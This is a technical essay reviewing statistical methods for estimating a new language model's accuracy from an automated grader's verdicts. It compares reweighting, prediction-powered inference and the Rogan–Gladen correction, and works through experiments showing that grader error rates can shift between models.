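θ_new = Σ Pr_new(Z = 1 | X = x) · Pr_new(X = x)
= Σ Pr_old(Z = 1 | X = x) · Pr_new(X = x)
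= Σ Pr_old(Z = 1 | X = x) · w(x) · Pr_old(X = x)
= the average of w(X)·Z over the old outputs.

The second line assumes covariate shift. The third replaces Pr_new(X = x) with w(x) · Pr_old(X = x), which works only if every output the successor can produce could also occur among the labelled ones (the overlap requirement). Another method based on the second line is to predict the human verdict on each new output from the old labels and average the predictions. Tasche suggests cross-checking this estimate against the reweighted one.

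Suppose 800 of the 1,000 labelled outputs are short and 200 are long. Of the successor's outputs, 40% are short and 60% are long. The weights are then 0.40/0.80 = 0.5 for short outputs and 0.60/0.20 = 3 for long ones. If humans judged 520 of the short outputs and 80 of the long ones correct, the weighted number of correct outputs is 520 × 0.5 + 80 × 3 = 500. The successor's estimated accuracy is therefore 500/1,000 = 0.50, compared with 0.60 for the predecessor.

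Unequal weights make the estimate less precise, because 200 long outputs now carry 60% of the total weight. A common measure of this loss is the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², which here is 1,000²/(800 × 0.25 + 200 × 9) = 500. The 1,000 old labels therefore give about as much precision as 500 labels on the successor's own outputs, and the standard error rises from 1.5 to 2.2 percentage points.

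The estimate of 0.50 assumes that the successor is right as often as its predecessor at each length, and it does not use the successor's grades. Suppose the grader passes 85% of the successor's short outputs and 70% of its long ones, for an overall pass rate of 0.76, as in the earlier example. Evaluators can then define kinds of output by both length and verdict.

| Kind of output | Number labelled | Share right | Share of successor's outputs | Weight |
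|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, passed | 520 | 0.92 | 0.34 | 0.65 |
| Short, failed | 280 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| Long, passed | 100 | 0.60 | 0.42 | 4.2 |
| Long, failed | 100 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 1.8 |

The estimate is now 0.61, and the effective sample size drops to about 430. Using the verdict alone gives 0.70. All these estimates assume covariate shift and differ only in what counts as a kind of output. If evaluators instead carried over sensitivity and specificity at each length, as in the stratified Rogan–Gladen correction, the same data would give 0.89.

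When outputs fall into a few groups, evaluators can find the weights by counting. When evaluators use the full text or many features, they usually train a classifier to tell old outputs from new ones. If they train it on equal numbers of each and it gives output x a probability c(x) of being new, the estimated weight is c(x)/(1 − c(x)). In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) used such weights to adapt a mapping from graders' scores to the probability that an answer is correct. They wanted a mapping learned on one type of task to work on another. Fixed rules, not humans, decided which answers were correct. The weights worked in artificial tests designed to satisfy covariate shift but failed between real types of task. Afrin and Shihab traced the failure to their use of word counts from the questions to represent the text.

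They therefore warn against treating a failed reweighting as proof that the covariate shift assumption is false. Reweighting may also fail because the two types of task don't overlap, the model behind the weights is wrong, or there is too little data. An evaluator who reweights by length and gets a bad estimate has learned little about whether raters would judge identical answers the same way.

The labelled outputs may also be an unrepresentative sample of the predecessor's outputs. For example, evaluators might send raters every output that the grader failed but only one in ten that it passed. Each labelled pass then has to count ten times before any adjustment for the new model. Ulichney and Coston multiply this selection weight by the weight for the change in population. Their method requires that selection depend only on recorded features and that every kind of output have some chance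 of being selected.

Weighting cannot make up for a lack of overlap. If 5% of the successor's outputs are of a kind that nobody has labelled, their accuracy could be anything from 0 to 1, so the overall accuracy is uncertain by five percentage points, however many old labels there are. Small overlap is also a problem, because a few old outputs get very large weights. Xu and Tibshirani (2022) note in *Estimation of prediction error with known covariate shift* that importance weighting works poorly in this situation, especially with many covariates.

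### Prediction-powered inference with weights

Ordinary prediction-powered inference, which corrects for the grader's average error on the old outputs, goes wrong if the grader makes more generous mistakes on long outputs and the successor writes more of them. Under covariate shift, evaluators can weight the old errors in the same way as the old labels. With m labelled outputs,

θ̂ = p̂ − (1/m) Σ w(X_j) · (Ẑ_j − Z_j).

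The weighted sum estimates the grader's average error on the successor's outputs. In the example, the grader passed 40 wrong short outputs and failed 40 right ones, so its errors on short outputs cancel out. It passed 40 wrong long outputs and failed 20 right ones, so it overstated accuracy on long outputs by 10 points. Since 60% of the successor's outputs are long, the weighted error is 6 points and the estimate is 0.76 − 0.06 = 0.70, compared with 0.74 without weights.

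*Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) tests a version of this method on US census data from California. The researchers estimated how income varies with age. Their labelled data came from the general population, and for the unlabelled data they sampled women with weight 0.8 and men with weight 0.2. The method's confidence intervals contained the true value. It needed 177 labelled people to show that income rises with age by more than a set amount, while a standard analysis of the labelled data needed 282. This was a favourable case, because both groups contained men and women and the researchers had created the shift themselves. For plankton counts from successive years, they used a label-shift method instead, because the main change was in how common plankton were.

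Zou, Witten and Williamson (2026), in *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation*, treat the case that matches a successor model, in which researchers want a result for the unlabelled population alone. In simplified form, their estimate of accuracy is

θ̂ = A + ω(p̂ − B),

where A is the reweighted share of right labels among the old outputs, B is the reweighted pass rate of the same outputs, and p̂ is the successor's pass rate. They choose the number ω so that, in large samples, using the verdicts never makes the estimate less precise than A alone. Setting ω to 1 gives the formula above. Their result assumes that the weights are known, as they are when researchers design the labelling themselves. Evaluators of a new model usually have to estimate them.

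This form also allows a partial check without new labels. If the weights capture every change in the outputs, B and p̂ should agree apart from sampling error. With weights based on length, A is 0.50 and B is 0.56, but the successor's pass rate, p̂, is 0.76. The successor's outputs must therefore differ from the old ones in some way besides length that affects the grader. The gap does not show whether the additional passes are right. Evaluators can't use this check on weights that include the verdict, because those weights always make B equal to p̂.

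### Reweighting old outputs or scoring new ones

Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, tested both the full-text and the feature-based approach on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena. Five model configurations answered every prompt:

- a base model, Llama 3.3 70B;
- a clone of the base model with a different random seed;
- a larger model, Llama 3.1 405B;
- the base model with a different system prompt;
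- a configuration that deliberately gave poor and confusing answers.

A cheap grader, GPT-4.1 nano, scored all the answers. The "true" labels were quality scores from 0 to 100 from GPT-5, a more expensive language model. No human labelled the answers, so the experiment doesn't test whether human verdicts stay the same. It shows only how well one model's scores predict another's.

In the feature-based approach, the researchers generated fresh answers from each configuration, scored them with the cheap grader, and converted the scores into predicted labels. They fitted the conversion on a small labelled sample using isotonic regression, which fits a curve that never falls as the score rises. In that sample, the predicted labels have the same average as the true labels. In a second version, they first combined the score and the answer's length into a single index, because graders often give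 long answers higher scores regardless of quality.

The full-text approach used only the base model's answers, weighting each by how much more likely each configuration was than the base model to write it. To calculate this, it fed each answer to both models and multiplied together the probabilities they gave to the answer's tokens (words or parts of words). A variant smoothed the weights so that a few answers would not dominate the result.

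| Method | Pairs of configurations ranked correctly | Typical error (0–1 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Old answers, raw weights | 38% | 0.160 |
| Old answers, smoothed weights | 47% | 0.025 |
| Fresh answers, raw grader scores | 91% | 0.083 |
| Fresh answers, converted scores | 92% | 0.022 |
| Fresh answers, converted scores with length | 94% | 0.026 |

Reweighting ranked pairs no better than guessing, which would get half of them right. Most of the advantage of fresh answers didn't depend on converting the scores, since even the raw scores ranked 91% of pairs correctly. Converting the scores mattered much more for estimating how good each configuration was. The small error for smoothed weights is misleading because the error figures leave out the deliberately poor configuration. The other four were probably so similar that an estimate near the base model's score would be almost right for all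 of them but useless for ranking them.

Landesberg and Narayan's main explanation is a lack of overlap. They counted an old answer as typical of a configuration if its average probability per token fell within the range that covers 90% of that configuration's own answers. By this measure, 80% of the base model's answers were typical of its clone, but only 49% were typical of the base model with a different prompt, 26% of the deliberately poor configuration and 19% of the larger model. They calculated that this low coverage inflated the standard errors by a factor of 24 to 61.

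Effective sample size did not reveal the problem. For the three configurations that differed from the base model, smoothing the weights raised the effective sample size from below 1% of the actual sample to above 80%, yet the rankings stayed near chance. Smoothing evens out the weights on the old answers but cannot add the kinds of answer that are missing.

The token probabilities were also unreliable. With raw weights, the clone's effective sample size should have been 100%, since it was the same model, but it was 26%. The researchers say they cannot separate the effect of bad probabilities from that of poor overlap. Better probabilities might therefore improve the rankings somewhat, although the paper also shows that coverage shrinks exponentially as answers get longer. Reweighting may still work for short outputs, for choices among a few tools, or for models that are nearly identical.

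Developers of a new model can nearly always run it, so they rarely have to rely on old outputs alone. Scoring fresh outputs removes the need for matching text but still depends on the assumption about features. The conversion has to be right on average for the new model, and Landesberg and Narayan recommend auditing it with a small number of new labels. Their results may be more favourable than evaluators would get with human labels, because the cheap grader and the model that supplied the labels were both from OpenAI and may have similar preferences.

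### Score conversion compared with the Rogan–Gladen correction

Landesberg and Narayan compared their score conversion with the Rogan–Gladen correction in a separate experiment on 9,999 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena. The grader, GPT-4o mini, predicted which answer in each pair people had preferred, and its average Youden's J was about 0.41. They varied the share of pairs in which the first answer won from 30% to 70% in the calibration set, then estimated that share in the test set, where it was about 51%.

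| | Score conversion | Rogan–Gladen correction |
|---|---|---|
| Bias when the calibration share is 0.30 | −0.14 | less than 0.007 on average, in either direction |
| Bias when the calibration share is 0.70 | +0.14 | less than 0.007 on average, in either direction |
| Typical error when the shares match | 0.009 | 0.032 |

When the two sets matched, score conversion had less than a third of the error of the Rogan–Gladen correction. Score conversion uses the whole score, while the Rogan–Gladen correction reduces the score to a yes or no and then divides by J. But when the shares differed, score conversion pulled the estimate about two-thirds of the way from the true share to the calibration share. Based on these figures, it would lose its advantage once the shares differed by about five percentage points, and a new model's accuracy can easily differ from the old one's by more than that.

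The test's design favours the Rogan–Gladen correction. The researchers changed how many pairs of each outcome were in the calibration set but kept the pairs within each outcome alike, which is label shift. If they had instead changed the mix of scores and kept the chance of winning at each score the same, score conversion would have been unbiased and the Rogan–Gladen correction generally would not have been. The experiment shows how much the choice between the two assumptions can affect the result, but not which assumption holds for real successor models.

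### When the human side changes

Covariate shift holds only if people judge the same output the same way as before. Their verdicts can change if new raters take over or if an organisation rewrites its guidelines. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) notes that human raters often disagree about criteria such as helpfulness and relevance. For these criteria, Pr(Z = 1 | X = x) depends on the raters as well as the output. Suppose a fifth of a model's outputs are borderline, and lenient raters accept them while strict raters reject them. If the share of lenient raters rises from 50% to 80%, the model's measured accuracy rises by six points even though its outputs have not changed.

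Stricter guidelines would also undermine the Rogan–Gladen correction, because the human labels define sensitivity and specificity. Suppose new guidelines count 50 of the 540 right passes in the original table of 1,000 outputs as wrong. Although neither the model nor the grader has changed, the predictive value of a pass falls from 0.87 to 0.79, and specificity falls from 0.80 to 0.71.

The old labels still measure success by the old standard, which may be all evaluators need to compare two models. They become misleading when evaluators combine them with labels made under the new guidelines or use them to predict what current raters would think. Evaluators can measure the change by asking current raters to relabel some of the predecessor's outputs without seeing the earlier labels. If many verdicts differ, at least part of the problem lies with the labels rather than the new model.

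A capable successor can also produce work that raters cannot check properly, such as a long proof or a large change to a program. Covariate shift may still hold for the full text, since raters would make the same mistake about the same proof whichever model wrote it. But their verdicts no longer reliably indicate whether the proof is correct. Suppose two models are each correct 70% of the time, and raters accept all the correct outputs. If raters catch 90% of the predecessor's errors but only 50% of the successor's more subtle ones, they will estimate the predecessor's accuracy at 73% and the successor's at 85%, a 12-point difference between two equally accurate models.

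Collecting more labels from the same raters would make this false improvement look more certain. Evaluators can instead give raters more time, reference solutions or software that checks part of the work. That changes the labelling procedure, so evaluators would also need to relabel some of the predecessor's outputs the same way before using them to judge the successor.

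## The view that each new model needs its own human labels

Label shift, conditional-error invariance and covariate shift are all assumptions about outputs that no human has labelled. Opponents of reusing error rates argue that evaluators don't need any of these assumptions, because they can have people label a random sample of each new model's outputs.

Afrin and Shihab provide the strongest theoretical support for this view. They prove that labelled old data and unlabelled new data cannot guarantee well-calibrated scores on the new data without some restriction on how correctness relates to outputs and scores. A grader's scores are calibrated if, for example, 80% of the outputs that score 0.8 are right. The calibration error is the average gap between an output's score and the share of outputs with that score that are right.

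The proof compares two hypothetical worlds. In both, evaluators have the same old labels, and all the new outputs look alike and get the same score. Humans would call a quarter of the new outputs right in one world and three-quarters in the other. Evaluators see identical data in both worlds, so any procedure must give the same estimate of the share that is right. An estimate of 0.5 is off by 0.25 in both worlds, and any other estimate is off by more in one of them. More old labels or a better algorithm would not help, because the worlds differ only in the labels for the new outputs, which nobody has collected.

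The same reasoning applies to accuracy. If nothing limits the grader's error rates on the successor, a pass rate of 0.76 could come from a model that is always right (if the grader's sensitivity is 0.76) or from one that is always wrong (if the grader's specificity is 0.24).

This result means that old error rates aren't guaranteed to carry over, but it doesn't show that they are usually wrong. Few evaluators would believe that a grader's specificity could fall from 0.80 to 0.24 between one model and the next. Even loose limits on the grader's error rates rule out most of the possibilities. If sensitivity on the successor is between 0.85 and 0.95 and specificity is between 0.70 and 0.90, the same pass rate implies an accuracy between 0.71 and 0.88. Evaluators with a reason to believe those limits would know that the successor improved on its predecessor's accuracy of 0.60 by between 11 and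 28 points.

Afrin and Shihab also show that knowing the accuracy on new data would not be enough to tell whether the old scores still mean the same thing. Suppose half of all outputs score 0.25 and half score 0.75, and the scores are perfectly calibrated on the old data, so 25% of the low-scoring outputs and 75% of the high-scoring ones are right. On the new data, those percentages could be reversed. Accuracy would still be 50%, but the calibration error would rise from 0 to 0.5.

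### Labels that describe the grader and labels that describe the model

Fiedler distinguishes two ways of using a labelled set. In judge-centric calibration, such as the Rogan–Gladen correction, evaluators use the labels to measure the grader's sensitivity and specificity, then apply those rates to any model. In model-specific calibration, the labels are for outputs from the model under evaluation, and the correction applies only to that model. Prediction-powered inference normally works this way.

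It would be convenient if prediction-powered inference, which is usually more precise, could also use a predecessor's labels. Fiedler proves that under the Rogan–Gladen assumption this gives nothing new. The proof uses PPI++, a version of prediction-powered inference with an adjustable weight λ:

θ̂ = Ȳ + λ(p̂ − p̂_cal).

Here Ȳ is the share of labelled outputs that are correct, p̂_cal is the grader's pass rate on the labelled outputs, and p̂ is its pass rate on the unlabelled outputs. A weight of 0 removes the grader's results from the estimate, and a weight of 1 gives ordinary prediction-powered inference.

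Suppose the labels come from the predecessor and the unlabelled outputs from the successor. In large samples the estimate is θ_old + λ(p_new − p_old). If the grader has the same error rates on both models, the pass-rate identity gives

p_new − p_old = J(θ_new − θ_old).

The estimate therefore equals θ_new only if λJ = 1, so λ has to be 1/J. The old labels also satisfy the identity exactly, which means that Ȳ = (p̂_cal + q̂0 − 1)/Ĵ. Substituting this and λ = 1/Ĵ into the formula gives

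θ̂ = (p̂_cal + q̂0 − 1)/Ĵ + (p̂ − p̂_cal)/Ĵ = (p̂ + q̂0 − 1)/Ĵ,

which is the Rogan–Gladen correction.

In the running example, the estimate is 0.60 + 0.14/0.70 = 0.80. Other weights give the other readings of the same pass rate.

| Weight λ | Estimate from old labels | What has to be equal for both models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | True accuracy |
| 0.71 | 0.70 | Predictive values |
| 1 | 0.74 | Average error |
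| 1/J = 1.43 | 0.80 | Sensitivity and specificity |

The weight of 0.71 minimises variance on the predecessor's own data. An evaluator who ran standard PPI++ software on old labels would get roughly this weight, and would therefore assume constant predictive values without having chosen to. With old labels, any choice of λ involves an assumption, whatever method is used to tune it.

### What the successor's own labels buy

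Suppose people label a random sample of the successor's outputs. On average, Ȳ equals the successor's true accuracy, and the labelled and unlabelled outputs have the same pass rate, so the term λ(p̂ − p̂_cal) averages zero. Chen and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased for any weight λ fixed in advance, at any sensitivity and specificity, even if the grader passes outputs at random. In practice, evaluators estimate the weight from the same labels, which can add error when there are few of them.

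A poor grader also does less damage to the PPI++ estimate than to the Rogan–Gladen estimate. When there are many more verdicts than human labels, the PPI++ weight that gives the most precise estimate is about θ(1 − θ)J/[p(1 − p)]. As Fiedler points out, this weight shrinks to 0 as J does, so the estimate relies increasingly on the human labels, while the factor 1/J in the Rogan–Gladen correction grows without limit. For a grader with sensitivity and specificity of 0.55 (J = 0.10) and a model with accuracy 0.80, a one-point error in the pass rate moves the Rogan–Gladen estimate by ten points and the PPI++ estimate by less than a tenth of a point.

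Chen and colleagues tested the methods on human votes between answers from Claude Opus 4 and three other models. The graders, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2, were weak, with J between 0.14 and 0.46. The researchers treated a random 10% of the votes for each pair of models, 41 to 49 votes, as labelled. Because these labels came from the models being compared, they protected the PPI++ estimates from the weak graders. The 90% confidence intervals from PPI++ contained the true win rate about as often as they should and averaged 0.27 to 0.30 wide. The Rogan–Gladen intervals averaged 0.76 to 0.96 wide, which is almost the whole range of possible win rates. However, by the usual formula the labelled votes alone would have given intervals about 0.25 wide, so the graders seem to have added nothing useful.

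In Fiedler's simulations, one model was five points more accurate than the other, and the grader's J was 0.3 on the weaker model. When J was 0.6 on the better model, applying the grader's error rates on the weaker model to both models gave a worse comparison than the raw pass rates did. PPI++ with separate labels for each model stayed comparatively stable. The simulated conditions favored model-specific calibration, but PPI++ was again the most consistent method in tests on real benchmark questions, though it was not always accurate.

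All of this depends on random sampling. If people label only the outputs that users complained about, the labeled outputs come from the right model but don't represent its outputs overall. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) separate what the labels establish from what the sampling adds. If people check 200 of 8,000 outputs, the labels establish the accuracy of only those 200, or 2.5%. The other 7,800 could in principle all be right or all be wrong, and only the random choice of the 200 justifies a conclusion about them.

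### The cost of labelling every model

The main objection is that human labelling takes too much time. New models appear every few weeks, and *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, from the National University of Singapore's research centre AICET, notes that human evaluation does not scale. AICET's researchers needed about 200 person-hours to label feedback from five models on 366 faulty high-school Python programs, or roughly 40 hours per model. A team that compares a dozen candidate models every quarter could not easily spend that much time on each.

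One reply is that evaluators need to label only a sample of the new model's outputs, and the sample's size depends on the precision they want, not on how many outputs the model produces. In the running example, about 600 new labels give the same precision as the 1,000 old ones. By the variance formula of Chen and colleagues, evaluators would need only about 350 new labels if they used PPI++ to combine them with the grader's verdicts on 10,000 outputs.

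Evaluators can also choose more carefully which outputs to label. Choi and colleagues sort a model's answers by the confidence the model reports, draw a random sample from each group, and weight the results by group size. The reported confidence can be inaccurate, as long as it separates answers that are more often right from those that are less often right. They simulated this for GPT-5.5 on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with known answers, where the model's true accuracy was 80.5%. With 200 labels divided among the groups in proportion to their size, the typical error was 2.5 points. Simple random sampling would have needed about 250 labels to do as well. Giving every group the same number of labels raised the error to 4.6 points, because most answers fell into one or two groups.

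Another reply is that reusing error rates avoids less labeling than it seems to because, as Fiedler points out, evaluators need labels for each model to find out whether the error rates are the same. Evaluators can also use those labels to estimate the successor's accuracy directly, and the labels are better suited to that. If the successor is right 80% of the time, 100 labels contain only about 20 wrong outputs, so the standard error of the grader's specificity is about 9 points. The same 100 labels give the successor's accuracy with a standard error of 4 points, or about 3 if evaluators also use the grader's verdicts.

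This argument is less persuasive for a long series of similar models. If evaluators confirm on several models that the error rates barely change, they have some reason to skip human labels for the next one. Fiedler accepts sharing error rates in that situation.

### Corrected grading compared with direct human scoring

Even without a change of model, it isn't obvious that human labels are best spent on measuring a grader. Lee and colleagues compare two uses of the same m labels on one model's outputs. Evaluators can estimate the grader's error rates from them and correct its pass rate on an unlimited number of further outputs, or they can simply report the share of the m outputs that humans called right. In large samples, the corrected pass rate is at least as precise when

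θ(1 − θ) ≥ [(1 − θ)·q0(1 − q0) + θ·q1(1 − q1)] / J².

The left side measures the sampling error of direct human scoring, and the right side measures the error from estimating sensitivity and specificity.

To meet this condition, a grader with equal sensitivity and specificity needs both to be at least 0.85 for a model that is right half the time, 0.89 for one that is right 80% of the time and 0.96 for one that is right 95% of the time. So as models improve on a fixed benchmark, the grader has to improve too. On the predecessor, using the grader in the running example, with rates of 0.90 and 0.80, takes about as many human labels as direct human scoring. On a successor with accuracy 0.80, direct scoring would need only three-quarters as many labels as using the grader.

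Lee and colleagues checked seven graders on Chatbot Arena votes that compared Alpaca-13B, an early open chatbot, with other models. None met the condition, although stronger graders such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. One of the seven, GPT-4.1 mini, did meet it when estimating GPT-4's win rate on AlpacaEval, another set of human preferences between answers. Whether correction is worthwhile therefore depends on the outputs and the human raters as well as the grader.

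Results with more recent graders are much the same. Choi and colleagues had each of eight models mark the answers of the other seven, which gave 56 pairs of model and grader on each of two benchmarks. For each pair, they calculated how many labels direct scoring would need for every label used to calibrate the grader.

| Result | MMLU-Pro (text) | MMMU-Pro (text and images) |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs where the grader saves labels | 6 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

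The best pair was GPT-5.5 grading Llama-3.1-8B, with a ratio of 1.45. Claude Sonnet 5 agreed with the answer key on 84% of GPT-5.5's answers, but its ratio was only 0.25, so calibrating it would take four times as many labels as scoring GPT-5.5 directly. Most of the graders accepted nearly all the right answers but also many wrong ones.

These figures favour the graders, because the calculation assumes evaluators can pick the best mix of right and wrong outputs for calibration before anyone knows which outputs are right. Running the grader also costs money. At October 2026 API prices, each of the six successful pairs would lower the total cost only if a human label cost more than a break-even price, which ranged from $0.09 to $21.55 across the pairs. Expert labels often cost more than that, but quick checks against an answer key may not.

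Both comparisons count all the calibration labels against a single model, so they don't show whether reusing a grader saves labels. Suppose calibrating a grader takes four times as many labels as scoring one model directly. If the error rates carry over to ten models, calibrating once still takes 60% fewer labels than scoring all ten directly. The low ratios weaken the case for using a grader on one model, but for a long series of models the case depends on whether the error rates carry over.

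Evaluators who label the successor's outputs can also use PPI++ to combine those labels with the grader's scores, instead of applying the Rogan–Gladen correction or ignoring the grader. With a well-chosen weight, PPI++ is at least as precise as direct human scoring in large samples, so evaluators then have to decide whether any extra precision justifies the cost of running the grader.

### Sharing labels across several models

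Some researchers compromise by using labels from several earlier models instead of one. AICET had 14 language models check feedback that each of the 14 had written on the Python programs. They recognised over 96% of valid feedback but caught less than 25% of invalid feedback. A majority vote of all 14 was off by as much as 14.8 percentage points. Counting feedback as invalid whenever at least four graders rejected it cut the largest error to 2.8 points. A regression that modelled each grader's sensitivity and specificity, using human labels for feedback from five of the models, cut it to 1.2 points.

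That is an impressive result for graders that miss most errors. But humans labelled feedback from only six models, so a correction fitted on five of them can be tested on only one. All 14 models also did the same task on the same programs, which probably made their mistakes more alike than if they had done different tasks.

Pooling labels from several earlier models shows how much a grader's error rates vary between models, which labels from a single model cannot show. Suppose the grader's sensitivity differed among five earlier models with a standard deviation of three points. If the successor is another typical member of the group, uncertainty about the grader's sensitivity on the successor's outputs alone adds about 3.8 points to the standard error of the successor's estimated accuracy. That is more than twice the sampling error of 1.6 points in the running example, and labelling more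 outputs from the same five models would hardly reduce it. Pooling therefore replaces the assumption of equal error rates with the weaker assumption that the successor resembles earlier models as much as they resemble each other, which may not hold for a model built with a new training method.

Afrin and Shihab also compared pooled labels with new ones, but they carried score conversions from one type of task to another, not from one model to another. They tried several formulas, including temperature scaling, which has one adjustable number that makes all the scores more or less extreme, and Platt scaling, which adds a second number that can shift them all up or down. The table shows how often the conversion made the probabilities worse than the raw scores.

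| Labels used to fit the conversion | Temperature scaling | Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|
| One other task | 13% | 34% |
| Seven other tasks, pooled | 17% | – |
| 16 labels from the new task | 9% | 12% |

Sixteen new labels helped Platt scaling a lot, probably because its second parameter still reflected the old task's accuracy. For temperature scaling, the differences are small compared with the uncertainty. On average, the pooled conversion improved the probabilities almost as much as the new labels did, so a simple correction fitted on varied data can be a reasonable fallback when no new labels are available.

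Evaluators can also combine a few new labels with limits on the grader's error rates. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the model's accuracy and the grader's sensitivity and specificity together by maximum likelihood, which picks the values that make the observed labels and verdicts most probable. It restricts sensitivity and specificity to set intervals. These limits reduce random error when labels are scarce, but they bias the estimate if an interval excludes the true value. The method's mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than that of other methods that treat all outputs alike. A version with separate rates for outputs on which the grader was more or less confident reduced the error by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative.

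Shen and colleagues' method sets the limits from the new labels, but they note that outside information could supply them. Old labels could provide that information. For example, evaluators might assume that specificity has stayed within ten points of its old value and use the new labels to estimate where in that range it lies. This is easier to defend than assuming that specificity has not changed, but the range still needs a justification.

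Landesberg and Narayan recommend auditing their score conversion by checking, on new labels for each model, whether the average difference between true and predicted labels is zero. The configuration that deliberately gave poor answers failed this test, because the conversion overstated its quality by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. When a model fails, they suggest refitting the conversion on that model's labels, adding the average difference to the estimate, or using only the human labels. Adding the average difference amounts to prediction-powered inference with the new model's labels, so the estimate no longer requires the old labels to apply to the new model.

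### Guidance on when to recheck a grader

Fiedler cites advice for developers from LangChain, which makes tools for building applications with language models, and from a January 2026 Microsoft engineering blog post. The advice is to rerun the evaluation on the same human-labelled data when the grader changes. This does not help with a new model, because an unchanged grader will reproduce its old error rates on the old outputs even if it grades the new model's outputs badly.

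Fiedler's own checklist covers a change of model. Under it, evaluators should state whether they shared calibration labels between models, how many labels they used, and which sources of uncertainty their intervals include. They should justify any sharing, because "it cannot be a default design choice". They should also report sensitivity, specificity and J with confidence intervals, and the difference in J between the models, and make weaker claims when J is low or the difference is large.

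Evaluators who compare only J can miss a serious change in a grader's error rates. A grader with sensitivity 0.90 and specificity 0.80 on the predecessor might have sensitivity 0.80 and specificity 0.90 on the successor. J is 0.70 in both cases, but a pass rate of 0.76 implies an accuracy of 0.80 with the old rates and 0.94 with the new ones. Evaluators therefore need to compare sensitivity and specificity separately, which requires enough right and wrong outputs from each model.

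## Do a grader's error rates differ from model to model?

Researchers can test whether a grader has the same sensitivity and specificity on two models if they know which of the models' outputs are right. Fiedler did this using the answer key to MMLU-Pro. Google's Gemma 3 12B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B, which Fiedler chose because they were about equally accurate, answered MMLU-Pro questions in mathematics, biology, law and engineering. Two other language models, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, graded the answers.

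Each subject had between 717 and 1,290 usable questions. A random third formed the calibration set, and the rest the test set. Qwen stood in for an old model with existing labels, and Gemma 3 for a new model with none. The "shared" correction estimates the grader's error rates from Qwen's calibration answers, then uses them in the Rogan–Gladen formula to correct both models' results. Each gap in the table is Gemma 3's result minus Qwen's.

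| Subject and grader | Sensitivity (Gemma 3 / Qwen) | Specificity (Gemma 3 / Qwen) | True gap | Gap in pass rates | Gap after shared correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Mistral Large | 0.89 / 0.95 | 0.51 / 0.57 | +0.003 | −0.046 | −0.089 |
| Mathematics, Gemma 4 | 0.88 / 0.92 | 0.76 / 0.75 | +0.003 | −0.038 | −0.057 |
| Biology, Mistral Large | 0.75 / 0.99 | 0.35 / 0.40 | +0.048 | −0.127 | −0.330 |
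| Biology, Gemma 4 | 0.75 / 0.98 | 0.44 / 0.55 | +0.048 | −0.115 | −0.218 |
| Law, Mistral Large | 0.86 / 0.84 | 0.28 / 0.34 | +0.026 | +0.025 | +0.126 |
| Law, Gemma 4 | 0.77 / 0.85 | 0.62 / 0.64 | +0.026 | −0.040 | −0.081 |
| Engineering, Mistral Large | 0.71 / 0.65 | 0.64 / 0.80 | +0.012 | +0.093 | +0.208 |
| Engineering, Gemma 4 | 0.48 / 0.51 | 0.89 / 0.92 | +0.012 | +0.012 | +0.029 |

The worst result is in biology, where Mistral Large passed 99% of Qwen's right answers but only 75% of Gemma 3's. Gemma 3 was about five points more accurate than Qwen, but the shared correction estimated that it was 33 points less accurate, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points less. The correction put Gemma 3's accuracy at 24%, when the true figure was 77%.

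Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates widens the gap the grader reports, even when that gap is in the wrong direction. In all eight rows, the corrected gap was further from the true gap than the raw one was, and in six its 95% interval excluded the true gap.

The correction did better at estimating a single model's accuracy in law. Mistral Large passed 72% of Gemma 3's law answers, although only 33% were right. Using Qwen's error rates lowered the estimate to 35%, because the grader was too lenient with both models by a similar amount. But the interval ran from 0% to 65%, so an evaluator could not have known how close the estimate was.

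### A check on J that missed the problem

In mathematics, Mistral Large's J was 0.40 for Gemma 3 and 0.52 for Qwen. The 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.25 to +0.02, so an evaluator who compared only J might have concluded that sharing labels was safe. Yet the shared correction produced a clear nine-point gap between two models that were practically tied. Fiedler calculates that the mismatch in error rates explains about five of the seven points by which the correction understated Gemma 3's accuracy, and that sampling error explains the rest.

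Comparing sensitivity and specificity separately would have shown clear differences that J did not. In mathematics, Mistral Large's sensitivity was six points lower for Gemma 3, with an interval from two to ten points. Most answers in mathematics were right, so the data fixed sensitivity quite precisely but specificity only roughly. J adds the two rates, so the uncertainty in specificity obscured the clear difference in sensitivity. In engineering, the difference in J was again unclear, but specificity was 16 points lower for Gemma 3, with an interval from 7 to 25. Across the whole study, four of the sixteen differences in sensitivity or specificity were clearly different from zero, compared with two of the eight differences in J.

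The rates may still have differed in the remaining twelve comparisons. Mistral Large's specificity in biology, for instance, could have been anywhere from 20 points higher for Qwen to 10 points higher for Gemma 3.

### What the graders saw

Fiedler's answer key scored only the letter each model chose. The graders saw the model's reasoning with the final letter removed, and had to decide whether it was accurate and sufficient to reach the correct answer. A response that reaches the right letter through bad reasoning is correct under the key, but a grader following its instructions should fail it. The sensitivity figures therefore partly measure how well each model's written reasoning supports its answers.

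This may explain the biology result. Mistral Large and Gemma 4 come from different companies, yet both passed 74.6% of Gemma 3's right answers and nearly all of Qwen's. That suggests the cause was something in Gemma 3's answers, perhaps thin explanations of recalled facts, and not a quirk of one grader. The result is also evidence against favouritism in this case, since Gemma 4 was harsher on its own relative than on Qwen.

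Because of the mismatch, the size of the biology effect doesn't reliably predict how large the effect would be in graders that see whole answers. But a similar problem can arise whenever a grader reacts to something that doesn't affect the human label, and one model's outputs have more of it than another's.

Chance variation in the calibration sample also contributed. Even when Fiedler corrected Qwen's biology results for Mistral Large using Qwen's own labels, so that no change of model was involved, the estimate was 0.58 and the true value was 0.72.

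Gemma 3 and Qwen also come from different companies, which trained them on different data. Two versions of one model would probably write more alike, which should make the grader's error rates on them more similar. But they would also usually differ more in accuracy than Gemma 3 and Qwen did, which could make the error rates less similar.

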